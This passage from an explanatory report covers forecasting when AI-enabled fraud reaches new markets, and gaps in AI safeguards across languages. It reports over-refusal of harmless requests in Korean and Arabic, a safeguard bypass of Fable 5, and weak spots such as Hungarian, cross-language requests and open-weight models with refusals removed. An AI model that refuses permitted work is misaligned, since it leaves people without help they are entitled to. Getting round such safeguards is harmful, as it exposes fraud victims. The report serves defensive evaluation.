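A single figure such as 62 per cent hides how little is known about the rate. Simulation carries the uncertainty through to the answer:

1. Draw a rate from the range that fits the data. For 6 arrivals in 75 market-months, the forecaster can use a gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 75, which has a mean of 0.08.
2. Draw an arrival date at that rate. If there are several routes into the market, draw a date for each and keep the earliest, as in the rule for competing routes.
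3. If the question is about recorded cases, add a random reporting delay.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the result falls before the deadline.

With one route and no delay, 95 per cent of the drawn rates lie between 0.029 and 0.156 a month. The corresponding chances of arrival within a year run from 30 to 85 per cent and average 59 per cent. If the forecast is published as "59 per cent, but anything from 30 to 85 is plausible", the bank's managers can see how much a few more months of data might change it.

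Uncertainty about the rate matters more when the forecast covers several markets. Suppose the bank also has branches in four neighbouring countries and wants to know the chance that all five markets stay untouched for a year. That chance is 0.8 per cent with the rate fixed at 0.08, but 2.9 per cent with the uncertain rate, because a low rate would apply to all five markets. In each run, the simulation must draw one rate and use it for all five, because drawing a separate rate for each would treat their outcomes as independent.

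The Bass model also needs simulation when there are only a few markets. On its smooth curve, 35 per cent of markets, or nearly three out of eight, have been reached after six months. But if p is 0.02 and none of the eight has been reached yet, the first arrival takes 1 / (8 × 0.02), or 6.25 months, on average. In the random versions that Langrené and colleagues review, arrivals happen one at a time and each raises the hazard for the remaining markets, so the second takes less than two months more on average. Half a year without arrivals, followed by several close together, is normal in this model, so a quiet period doesn't mean a bank is safe.

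### Whether lags are getting shorter

If crime tools are spreading faster each year, forecasts based on past lags will be too late. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 lawful technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. This makes it plausible that newer crime tools will spread faster too, but a bank can't use a 200-year trend to work out how much to shorten an estimate for next year.

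Recent data can make newer tools seem to spread faster than older ones. A tool that appeared in January 2026 can't have a recorded lag of more than 11 months by December 2026, however slowly it spreads. In the invented table, the tool's average observed lag rose from 4 months when it was 6 months old to 6.5 months when it was 18 months old. Forecasters can avoid this false trend by comparing tools at the same age, for example by their arrivals per market-month in the first six months.

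The constant-hazard model forecasts only when a technology arrives in a country, and sooner arrival doesn't mean that the technology becomes equally common everywhere. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) fits 25 technologies in 139 countries with one common curve, shifted sideways for the adoption lag and vertically for how intensively each country uses the technology. Criminals could start using a tool in two countries in the same month and then cheat ten times as many people in the one where banks run fewer checks.

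Data on lawful AI use so far show no sign of shrinking lags. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, based on data from the company's own products and adjusted for differences between countries. The figures for the second quarter are from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition:

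| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 0.68 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 0.74 |

The gap between North and South widened in points and also grew slightly in logits. A gap in points can widen even when the lag is constant, as it did for the Qwen models. The South hasn't reached the North's level of early 2025, so it is at least a year behind. At the North's recent growth rate, the lag is roughly two and a half years. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the adjusted language gap from 2024 to 2025, though one year is a short time in which to detect a change.

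Some countries are catching up quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43 per cent in South Korea and 34 per cent in Japan. Microsoft thinks better models in Asian languages are one of the main reasons. On MMLU, the gap between English and Japanese scores fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o. But Microsoft also mentions new national policies in Japan, and GPT-4o came out in 2024, well before most of this growth.

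### Whether lawful use predicts crime

Microsoft publishes figures on lawful AI use every quarter for most of the world, which would be convenient for forecasting if lawful use predicted criminal use. In the first quarter of 2026, 32.2 per cent of working-age Hungarians used AI, slightly more than the 31.3 per cent of Americans. The Hungarian language doesn't seem to deter many people from using AI, which is weak evidence that models write it well enough to be useful to a fraudster.

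But these figures count users where they live, and scammers often live somewhere else. When the group in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write to Rwandans, it added to AI use in Cambodia. Japan's case also weighs against predicting crime from lawful use, since it ranked only 48th in the world for AI use in early 2026, after a record year for phishing. The figures also measure the attackers' countries poorly. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and many of the best-known phishing kits have Chinese-speaking sellers.

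There seems to be no published test of whether lawful AI use predicts AI-enabled crime. Until there is one, the bank can try lawful use as a covariate alongside income, and keep it only if it improves forecasts of arrivals that have already happened.

### Testing the forecast on past data

A backtest hides the later part of the record, makes a forecast from the rest and compares it with what happened. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of

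(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The bank can go back to month 6 in its invented table, when criminals had reached four of the eight markets, and forecast the chance that they will reach each of the other four by month 18. They reached two of these, in months 9 and 14. The baseline forecast is 50% for each market, because criminals using earlier tools reached half of such markets within the following year.

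| Method | Rate per month | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of observed lags only (4 months) | 0.25 | 95% | 0.45 |
| Constant hazard with censoring (4 / 40) | 0.10 | 70% | 0.29 |
| The same, pooled with earlier tools (8 / 90) | 0.089 | 66% | 0.27 |
| Baseline | none | 50% | 0.25 |

Ignoring the untouched markets was by far the worst mistake. Pooling helped a little, but the 50 per cent baseline still scored better, because criminals reached exactly half the markets and no single forecast for all four could then beat 50 per cent. If criminals had reached one more, the constant hazard would have scored 0.19 and beaten the baseline. Four outcomes from one tool can't establish which method is better, so the bank should repeat the test with many tools and several cut-off dates. The published record contains too few real lags between countries for such a test.

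A backtest must use only what the forecaster could have known at the time. The FBI now traces the Outsider kit's thefts back to July 2023, but a backtest of a forecast from early 2025 can't include them, because nobody had published them by then. Hiding markets at random and keeping the rest is also a mistake. If a kit update hit Slovakia, Austria and Hungary in the same week, a model fitted to data from the first two would predict the third easily, and the test would overstate its skill. Hiding everything after a certain date, or all the data on one tool at a time, is closer to the real task.

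The bank should also check calibration. If its forecasts are well calibrated, criminals will have reached about 70 per cent of the markets to which it gave about a 70 per cent chance. The Brier score penalises a missed arrival and a false alarm equally, so the bank can't use the score to decide how high the probability must be before it warns customers.

### When expert judgement should override the fit

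A fitted rate assumes that the future will resemble the months in the table, so an expert who knows that something has changed should override it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from lawful use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025, it overtook ChatGPT within days as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store, and AI use around the world accelerated. A curve fitted to 2024 data would not have predicted this. The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 similarly broke the trend for anyone forecasting how soon attackers could exploit software flaws.

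The bank would have good reason to override if, for example, a seller advertised live Hungarian voices, a new law delayed transfers, or police arrested the people who receive stolen money. When a tool has only one or two arrivals, the decision is also largely a matter of judgement, because the pooled rate depends mostly on which earlier tools the forecaster considers similar. A frightening news story about a scam in another country isn't a good reason to override if the table already includes that country.

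The expert should change an input rather than the final percentage. If the bank's fraud team believes that the new Hungarian voices will triple the hazard rate, it goes from 0.08 to 0.24, and the chance of arrival within three months goes from 21 to 51 per cent. Colleagues can then argue about whether "triple" is right, which is easier than arguing about whether 51 per cent feels too high. Changing the input also keeps the forecasts for 3, 6 and 12 months consistent.

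The bank should save the model's original forecast next to the expert's and score both when the answer is known. If the expert's overrides score worse than the model's original forecasts over 20 or 30 questions, the fraud team should require stronger evidence before overriding the model again.

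## Checking whether safeguards reach a language in time

Even with a good forecast of when cloned-voice calls will reach Hungary, the bank won't know whether anything will stop them. The developer of a closed model has three main safeguards. The model can refuse a harmful request. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, can block what the model lets through. The developer can also monitor for accounts that misuse the service and close them. All three safeguards may work in English long before they work in Hungarian.

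### Calculating the exposure gap

The exposure gap for a language is the date when safeguards began to work in it minus the date when the model became useful for harm in it. Nobody seems to have published both dates for any language, so the figures in this example are invented.

A developer tests a model's Hungarian every six months. It counts the model as useful for harm once native speakers judge at least half of its phone-scam scripts good enough to use. It can measure this on an internal version that never refuses. The developer counts the safeguards as working once at most 2 per cent of harmful requests get through.

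| Test | Usable scripts | Harmful requests the model answers | Share of those answers the classifiers miss | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 30% | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| July 2026 | 60% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| January 2027 | 75% | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| July 2027 | 85% | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The model passes the first mark in July 2026 and the safeguards pass theirs in July 2027, so the measured exposure gap is 12 months. Either could have happened at any time since the previous test, so the true gap is between 6 and 18 months. If the safeguards had passed first, the gap would be negative and Hungarians would never have been exposed to this model.

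The developer has to measure the classifiers on the harmful requests that the model answered, because the model and its classifiers often fail on the same unfamiliar phrases. Suppose that in July 2027 the model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests, and the classifiers miss 10 per cent of all harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1 per cent gets through, but the real figure is 2 per cent because the classifiers miss 20 per cent of the requests that the model answers.

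A small test can't show that the safeguards work well enough, because they would have to block about 150 harmful requests in a row for the developer to be 95 per cent confident that less than 2 per cent get through. Monitoring needs a separate test because it relies on patterns across an account's activity. The developer could run dummy accounts in Hungarian and record how many its staff find within a week.

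### What the tests have found

*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, an early safety benchmark covering 14 kinds of scenario in ten languages, and argued that developers needed to train models to be safe in languages other than English. Later studies have found less uniform results.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from seven other countries and the EU. The participants started with 699 English prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Translating them into nine other languages produced over 6,000 new prompts. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts, and human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

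On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Acceptable answers were least common when prompts tried to override the safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. English did worse than several other languages on privacy. The results come from a single run per language on two models that are now old, so they are a rough guide at best.

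Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, tested nine models in 12 languages, including Hungarian. These are some of their vulnerability scores, on which lower is safer:

| Model | English | Czech | Hungarian | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 16.2 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 31.3 |
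| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 33.2 | 47.0 |

For the two safest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hungarian was the worst of all 12 languages, with about twice the English score. The amount of text online can't explain this, because Ning and colleagues put Arabic in the same resource group as Hungarian, and Claude did better in Arabic than in English, though it also refused many harmless requests in Arabic. But the questions differ between languages, so the Hungarian ones may be harder. Half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise harmful text rather than whether it refuses to write it.

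Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of failure. They gave 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million answers. They analysed these with a method from exam research, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the pupil is a model and a correct answer is a safe one:

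P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. A request with a high α separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is zero, the chance of a safe answer is 88 per cent. Raising γ to 0.5 and τ to 1 lowers it to 62 per cent.

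A developer can use τ to find which requests need fixing in a language. High values were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and in requests about theft, property crime and weapons. An average over all kinds of harm could therefore understate the risk to a bank in a given language. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, but 16 of those were versions of Grok and four were versions of DeepSeek, so the result doesn't show a general reversal. Zhang and colleagues also counted the same model several times, at different randomness settings. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. In low-resource languages, models were more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, which a single run like the joint exercise can't detect.

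### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models in English and Korean. On short, plain requests, five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average. Five open-weight models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points.

On longer requests that experts had refined to get past safeguards, nearly all the models gave less harmful answers in Korean. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because the experts had refined the wording on American models and translation weakened its effect. The models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, so some of the extra safety was indiscriminate. In another benchmark, CAGE, requests adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations, whereas Lee and colleagues found that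 Korean settings usually made answers safer. CAGE used requests written by a language model and covered a broader range of harms.

Published results for the newest models are hard to use because developers combine the languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives only combined results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of them without any product instructions, and to 99.53 per cent on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. Anthropic also combined the languages in its results for Claude Opus 5.

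A combined failure rate limits how high the rate in any one language can be. If the seven languages had equal numbers of requests and all the failures were in one of them, that language's failure rate would be 37 per cent without instructions (7 × 5.33) and 3.3 per cent on Claude.ai (7 × 0.47). The Claude.ai result is therefore reassuring for all seven languages, but the result without instructions is compatible with a serious weakness in one. Neither result limits the possible rate for Hungarian, which Anthropic didn't include.

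Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. Without instructions, Claude Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94 per cent of the same kind of requests, 2.3 percentage points more than its successor. Criminals can choose the best model for their purpose, so the exposure gap starts when one available model is good enough for the crime and ends only when safeguards work on every such model.

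Safeguards still differ widely between South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages with over 1.2 billion speakers and found only 12.8 per cent agreement between languages. Its prompts concern subjects such as caste, religion and health, so the results may not apply to fraud.

Even people who follow this work disagree about how common multilingual safety training is. A comment posted with *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a 2025 survey, calls it standard practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few well-resourced languages. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, so it should be well placed to know.

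Someone could answer the question for Hungarian with fairly little work by running the newest models on LinguaSafe, which is public, and comparing the results with the 2025 scores. The questions have been online since August 2025, so a fresh set in Hungarian would help check for contamination.

### How a test can give the wrong date

Most tests use another language model as the judge, because people can't read millions of answers. In the joint exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Japanese has plenty of training data, so a judge needs checking even in well-resourced languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the same exercise, had drawn attention to Telugu and Farsi,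 which have less training data.

The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these because of the warning. A lenient judge makes safeguards appear to work earlier than they do, which shortens the measured exposure gap. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of all answers, including 15 per cent that it should have rejected, the true rate is 80 per cent.

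Newer judges may be better. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of GPT-5.2's judgments against those of two people, who agreed with 93 to 97 per cent of its decisions about whether an answer was safe. But the study didn't include Japanese or Telugu, and the check relied on Google Translate for most of the languages it did include. Lee and colleagues found that a panel of judges that works well in one language can do badly in another. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 out of 1 on them, but only 0.75 on the Korean prompts with Korean settings.

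Translating a test prompt can change what it asks. Native speakers checked Zhang and colleagues' prompts in three languages and found noticeable problems in 11 per cent of the prompts. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so answering it would not be a safeguard failure. For LinguaSafe, a language model's first translations contained errors in 71 per cent of a Bengali sample and 36 per cent of a Malay one. Automatic checks, rewriting and human review reduced these error rates to 12 and 3 per cent.

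Even a perfectly translated test can fail to match local laws and local crimes. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether models would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so helping was legal. A test translated from English will also miss frauds that exist only in Hungary. The bank could fill this gap by giving developers examples from its own fraud cases, with customers' details removed.

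The date when the model became useful can be wrong as well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it, and building a baseline for each language, for example from web searches. If a Hungarian gang can copy a good scam script from a website, a model that writes an equally good one hasn't added much.

A test may find a failure without showing which part of the system caused it. The Forum says it is unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because of the model, the classifiers around it or both, and advises testing the model and the finished product separately. In Anthropic's tests, adding product instructions to the same model reduced its failure rate from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent, and neither figure includes the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. A developer can usually retrain a classifier faster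 than a large model, so finding the cause helps to forecast when the exposure gap will end.

### Which languages to test first

The Forum's July 2026 brief addresses weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but its main proposal could also apply to fraud. Since no developer can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full tests of a model's capabilities, further languages would get basic tests, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Tests of whether people can get around the safeguards should cover more languages, because attackers can choose any language.

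Developers would choose the top tier by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. The brief doesn't name the languages or explain how to weigh these criteria against each other, and different criteria give very different lists:

- Ranking by speakers puts English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at the top. Hungarian, with about 13 million speakers, would come far down the list.
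- Ranking by threat activity depends on whose language counts. Chinese ranks high as a language of phishing-kit sellers, and Japanese as a language of their victims. For cyberattacks the attacker's language matters more, but a bank has to think about both.
- Ranking by forecast arrival date favours languages that are about to lose their protection, whatever their size, so Hungarian could come first.

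To compare the three rankings, suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards for each language and can work on only one at a time. Live cloned-voice calls already work in Japanese, and will work in Hungarian in 6 months and in Hindi in 12. (These dates are invented.) If threat activity is highest in Japanese and lowest in Hungarian, the results are:

| Ranked by | Order | Japanese (125 million speakers) | Hindi (600 million) | Hungarian (13 million) | Total exposure |
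|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Hindi, Japanese, Hungarian | 12 months | 0 months | 12 months | 1,656 million speaker-months |
| Threat activity | Japanese, Hindi, Hungarian | 6 months | 0 months | 12 months | 906 million speaker-months |
| Arrival date | Japanese, Hungarian, Hindi | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4,428 million speaker-months |

Ranking by arrival date alone treats the three languages equally but leaves the most people exposed. The dates are still essential because they show that Hindi can wait six months without leaving its speakers exposed. If the calls already worked in Hindi, the developer should start there. Small languages tend to come last in calculations like this, which is a good argument for the Forum's minimum level of safety.

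Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. AILuminate, from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, tests for 12 kinds of harm in English, Chinese and French, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, the signatories recognised the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages. Developers need to do both together, because improving a model's Hungarian without testing its safeguards in Hungarian makes the exposure gap start earlier without making it end any sooner.

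### Requests in other languages and open-weight models

Some scammers, like the ChatGPT users in Cambodia, give a model Chinese text to translate. Safeguards that work perfectly on Hungarian requests may not stop them from targeting Hungarians, because whether the model refuses depends partly on how well it recognises fraud in Chinese. A classifier that checks the model's output could still flag the Hungarian translation, but a single friendly message from a long scam may look harmless in any language.

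Developers should therefore test requests in one language that ask for answers in another. The 12 languages in LinguaSafe give 132 such pairs, too many to test in depth, but the bank needs only those with answers in Hungarian and requests in a language used by gangs that target Hungary. If 2 per cent of harmful requests get past safeguards in Hungarian but 9 per cent do in another language those gangs write, the exposure gap hasn't ended.

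An open-weight model is harder to safeguard because the developer's classifiers and monitoring don't run on a downloaded copy, and criminals can remove the model's refusals. In the invented example, the closed model's safeguards start working in July 2027. If an open-weight model can write equally good Hungarian scripts by January 2027, criminals can use it instead, and Hungarians remain exposed after July.

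After that, protection has to come from outside the model, for example from delays on payments to new accounts, phone companies that block suspicious calls, and customers who hang up and ring the bank themselves. The bank should test these defences every six months too. It should record the date they begin to work, and keep it separate from the date for the developers' safeguards.

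## Deciding which countries and defenders get access first

Defences outside the model take months to build, but defenders can start sooner if they get a new model before criminals do. Staged access means releasing a capability to chosen users first and widening the group over time. Its best-documented use is for hacking capabilities, where language barriers protect almost nobody. When a closed model is the first to have a new hacking ability, defenders in some countries may get access to it much later than others, or not at all. An open-weight model that later has the same ability reaches every country on the same day.

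### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own products and in other widely used software, and it didn't plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

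In Britain, AISI tested Claude Mythos and published its assessment on 13 April, while most of Europe had to rely on published information. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies spoke to Politico, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Even the BSI had not been able to test the model. The Decoder attributes the difference more to expertise than to regulation. AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office was struggling to hire because of rigid pay scales and slow procedures. Anthropic also held talks with British and European banks that spring, and OpenAI offered Europe its GPT-5.5 model, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability.

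Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the second round on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among those added. Business Today (2026) repeats the Financial Times's list of 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list doesn't include Hungary or any country in Africa or Latin America. But it is missing at least one country, and IDM reports that Anthropic refused to confirm it.

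| Date in 2026 | Days after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its assessment |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | 66 | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
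| 26 June | 80 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 25 August | 140 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | 182 | Anthropic opens applications for its Mythos models to security teams in general |

### The export control directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking. Three days after Anthropic released them, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against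 a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls this a narrow bypass that gave no ability beyond what other public models already offered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had stopped, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

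American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The government approved some of them on 26 June. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so partners using only Mythos Preview should have been able to keep working. But any foreign defender that had moved to the newer model lost it for more than two weeks through no fault of its own. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their tools depend on a frontier model and to be ready to reroute them.

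### How access stands now

Since 6 October, organisations no longer need an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which cover models up to Claude Mythos 5.2 and relax the safeguards to different degrees:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | two days |
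| Red Team Access | authorised test attacks | organisations | two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | organisations | none |

The published requirements for Defense Access cover identity, security controls and the kind of work, but don't mention nationality. The bank in Budapest could therefore apply, and might have an answer within two days. If it uses Claude through a cloud provider, it would wait about five more business days for Mythos. It must use multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December.

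Smaller banks often hire a security firm instead of employing their own testers. The firm can apply for access itself, and with a separate approval it can use the model on its customers' behalf. One firm in Budapest with both approvals could serve many Hungarian banks.

Nationality may still matter in the top tier. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government, so a foreign government would help decide whether a Hungarian bank could run the most dangerous tests on its payment connections.

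### The usable-time sum

A defender can estimate what early access is worth with one subtraction:

usable time = release lag − access delay − time to fix

The release lag and the access delay both start at the closed model's launch, and the access delay ends when the defender can use that model. The release lag minus the access delay is the number of days to spare. If it is negative, the defender's flaws stay open for that many days after anyone can download the ability to exploit them.

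Suppose the release lag is six months (183 days) and an organisation needs 90 days to fix what the model finds. If it joined Glasswing at launch on 7 April, it has 183 − 90 = 93 days to spare. If it joined on 2 June, 56 days later, it has 183 − 56 − 90 = 37. These figures slightly understate the difference, because many launch partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April and the newcomers still had to pass security checks after 2 June.

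Each day of interruption reduces the total by one day. If an organisation in the second group had depended on Mythos 5 and could do nothing from 12 June to 1 July, its 37 days would have fallen to 18.

Fixing flaws a day faster helps defenders as much as getting access a day earlier, and may be easier to achieve. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic considered checking, disclosing and patching them to be the bottleneck. Some organisations can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the techniques its engineers developed for directing them, so access alone would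 not have produced the same result. A hospital that has to schedule downtime for each old machine may need much longer than 90 days to patch them all.

### Testing the six-month assumption

Anthropic made its own forecast on 2 June. It expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Counted from the launch in April, that is a release lag of 239 to 421 days, longer than the 183 days in the example. (It also assumes that someone would publish such a model's weights, which Anthropic said only that companies could do.)

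Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". If GLM-5.3 is one of them, the release lag was about 140 days, and an organisation that joined on 2 June and needed 90 days was six days late.

Whether GLM-5.3 counts as having caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the threshold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model solved 54.4 per cent of ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than twice its predecessor's score but well short of Claude Mythos 5's 78.0 per cent. On Epoch AI's hacking index, it roughly matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from its August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. By that measure, no open model had caught up with Mythos Preview when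 Epoch AI published the result on 16 October, 192 days after Mythos Preview's launch.

| When an open model has the ability | Release lag in days | Days to spare, joined 7 April | Days to spare, joined 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's weights | 140 | 50 | −6 |
| Six months after launch | 183 | 93 | 37 |
| After 16 October, going by Epoch AI's index | over 192 | over 102 | over 46 |
| Six months after Anthropic's forecast | 239 | 149 | 93 |
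| Twelve months after Anthropic's forecast | 421 | 331 | 275 |

Defenders should plan for the shortest of these lags. An attacker only needs a model that can exploit the flaws in a particular hospital or bank, even if it doesn't match Mythos Preview on every test. Anthropic's forecast also concerned "many" companies, but it takes only one to make the weights public.

### When a fix helps the attacker

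Fixing a flaw can show attackers where to look, as it did in Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, but the model still recognised them, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). A victim only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files on the computer, according to Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

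GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, according to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed the vulnerability the attacks relied on. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000, though a stronger model might succeed. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview could turn a substantial share of recent Firefox and Windows fixes into working attacks, so the problem isn't limited to GLM-5.3 or Firefox.

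When an open model already has the ability, there is no release lag left. The attacker needs only the time to build the attack, while the defender has to wait for the update. Suppose an update ships ten days after its code becomes public, and a user installs it three days later. If the attack takes two days to build, the user is exposed for 11 days. Giving that user early access to a better model would not help. The remedy is to ship the update sooner, and Epoch AI's researchers also advise developers not to fix several flaws at once if attackers could combine them.

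Early access for some defenders can therefore put others at risk. Mozilla's 423 fixes made Firefox safer for everyone who installed them, but each one could also show attackers how to target people who hadn't. Many of the weaknesses that INTERPOL reported across Africa were publicly known flaws in systems nobody had updated. A wave of fixes from American companies could leave such systems more exposed for a time, unless organisations there get help installing updates as well as finding flaws.

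### What open developers hold back

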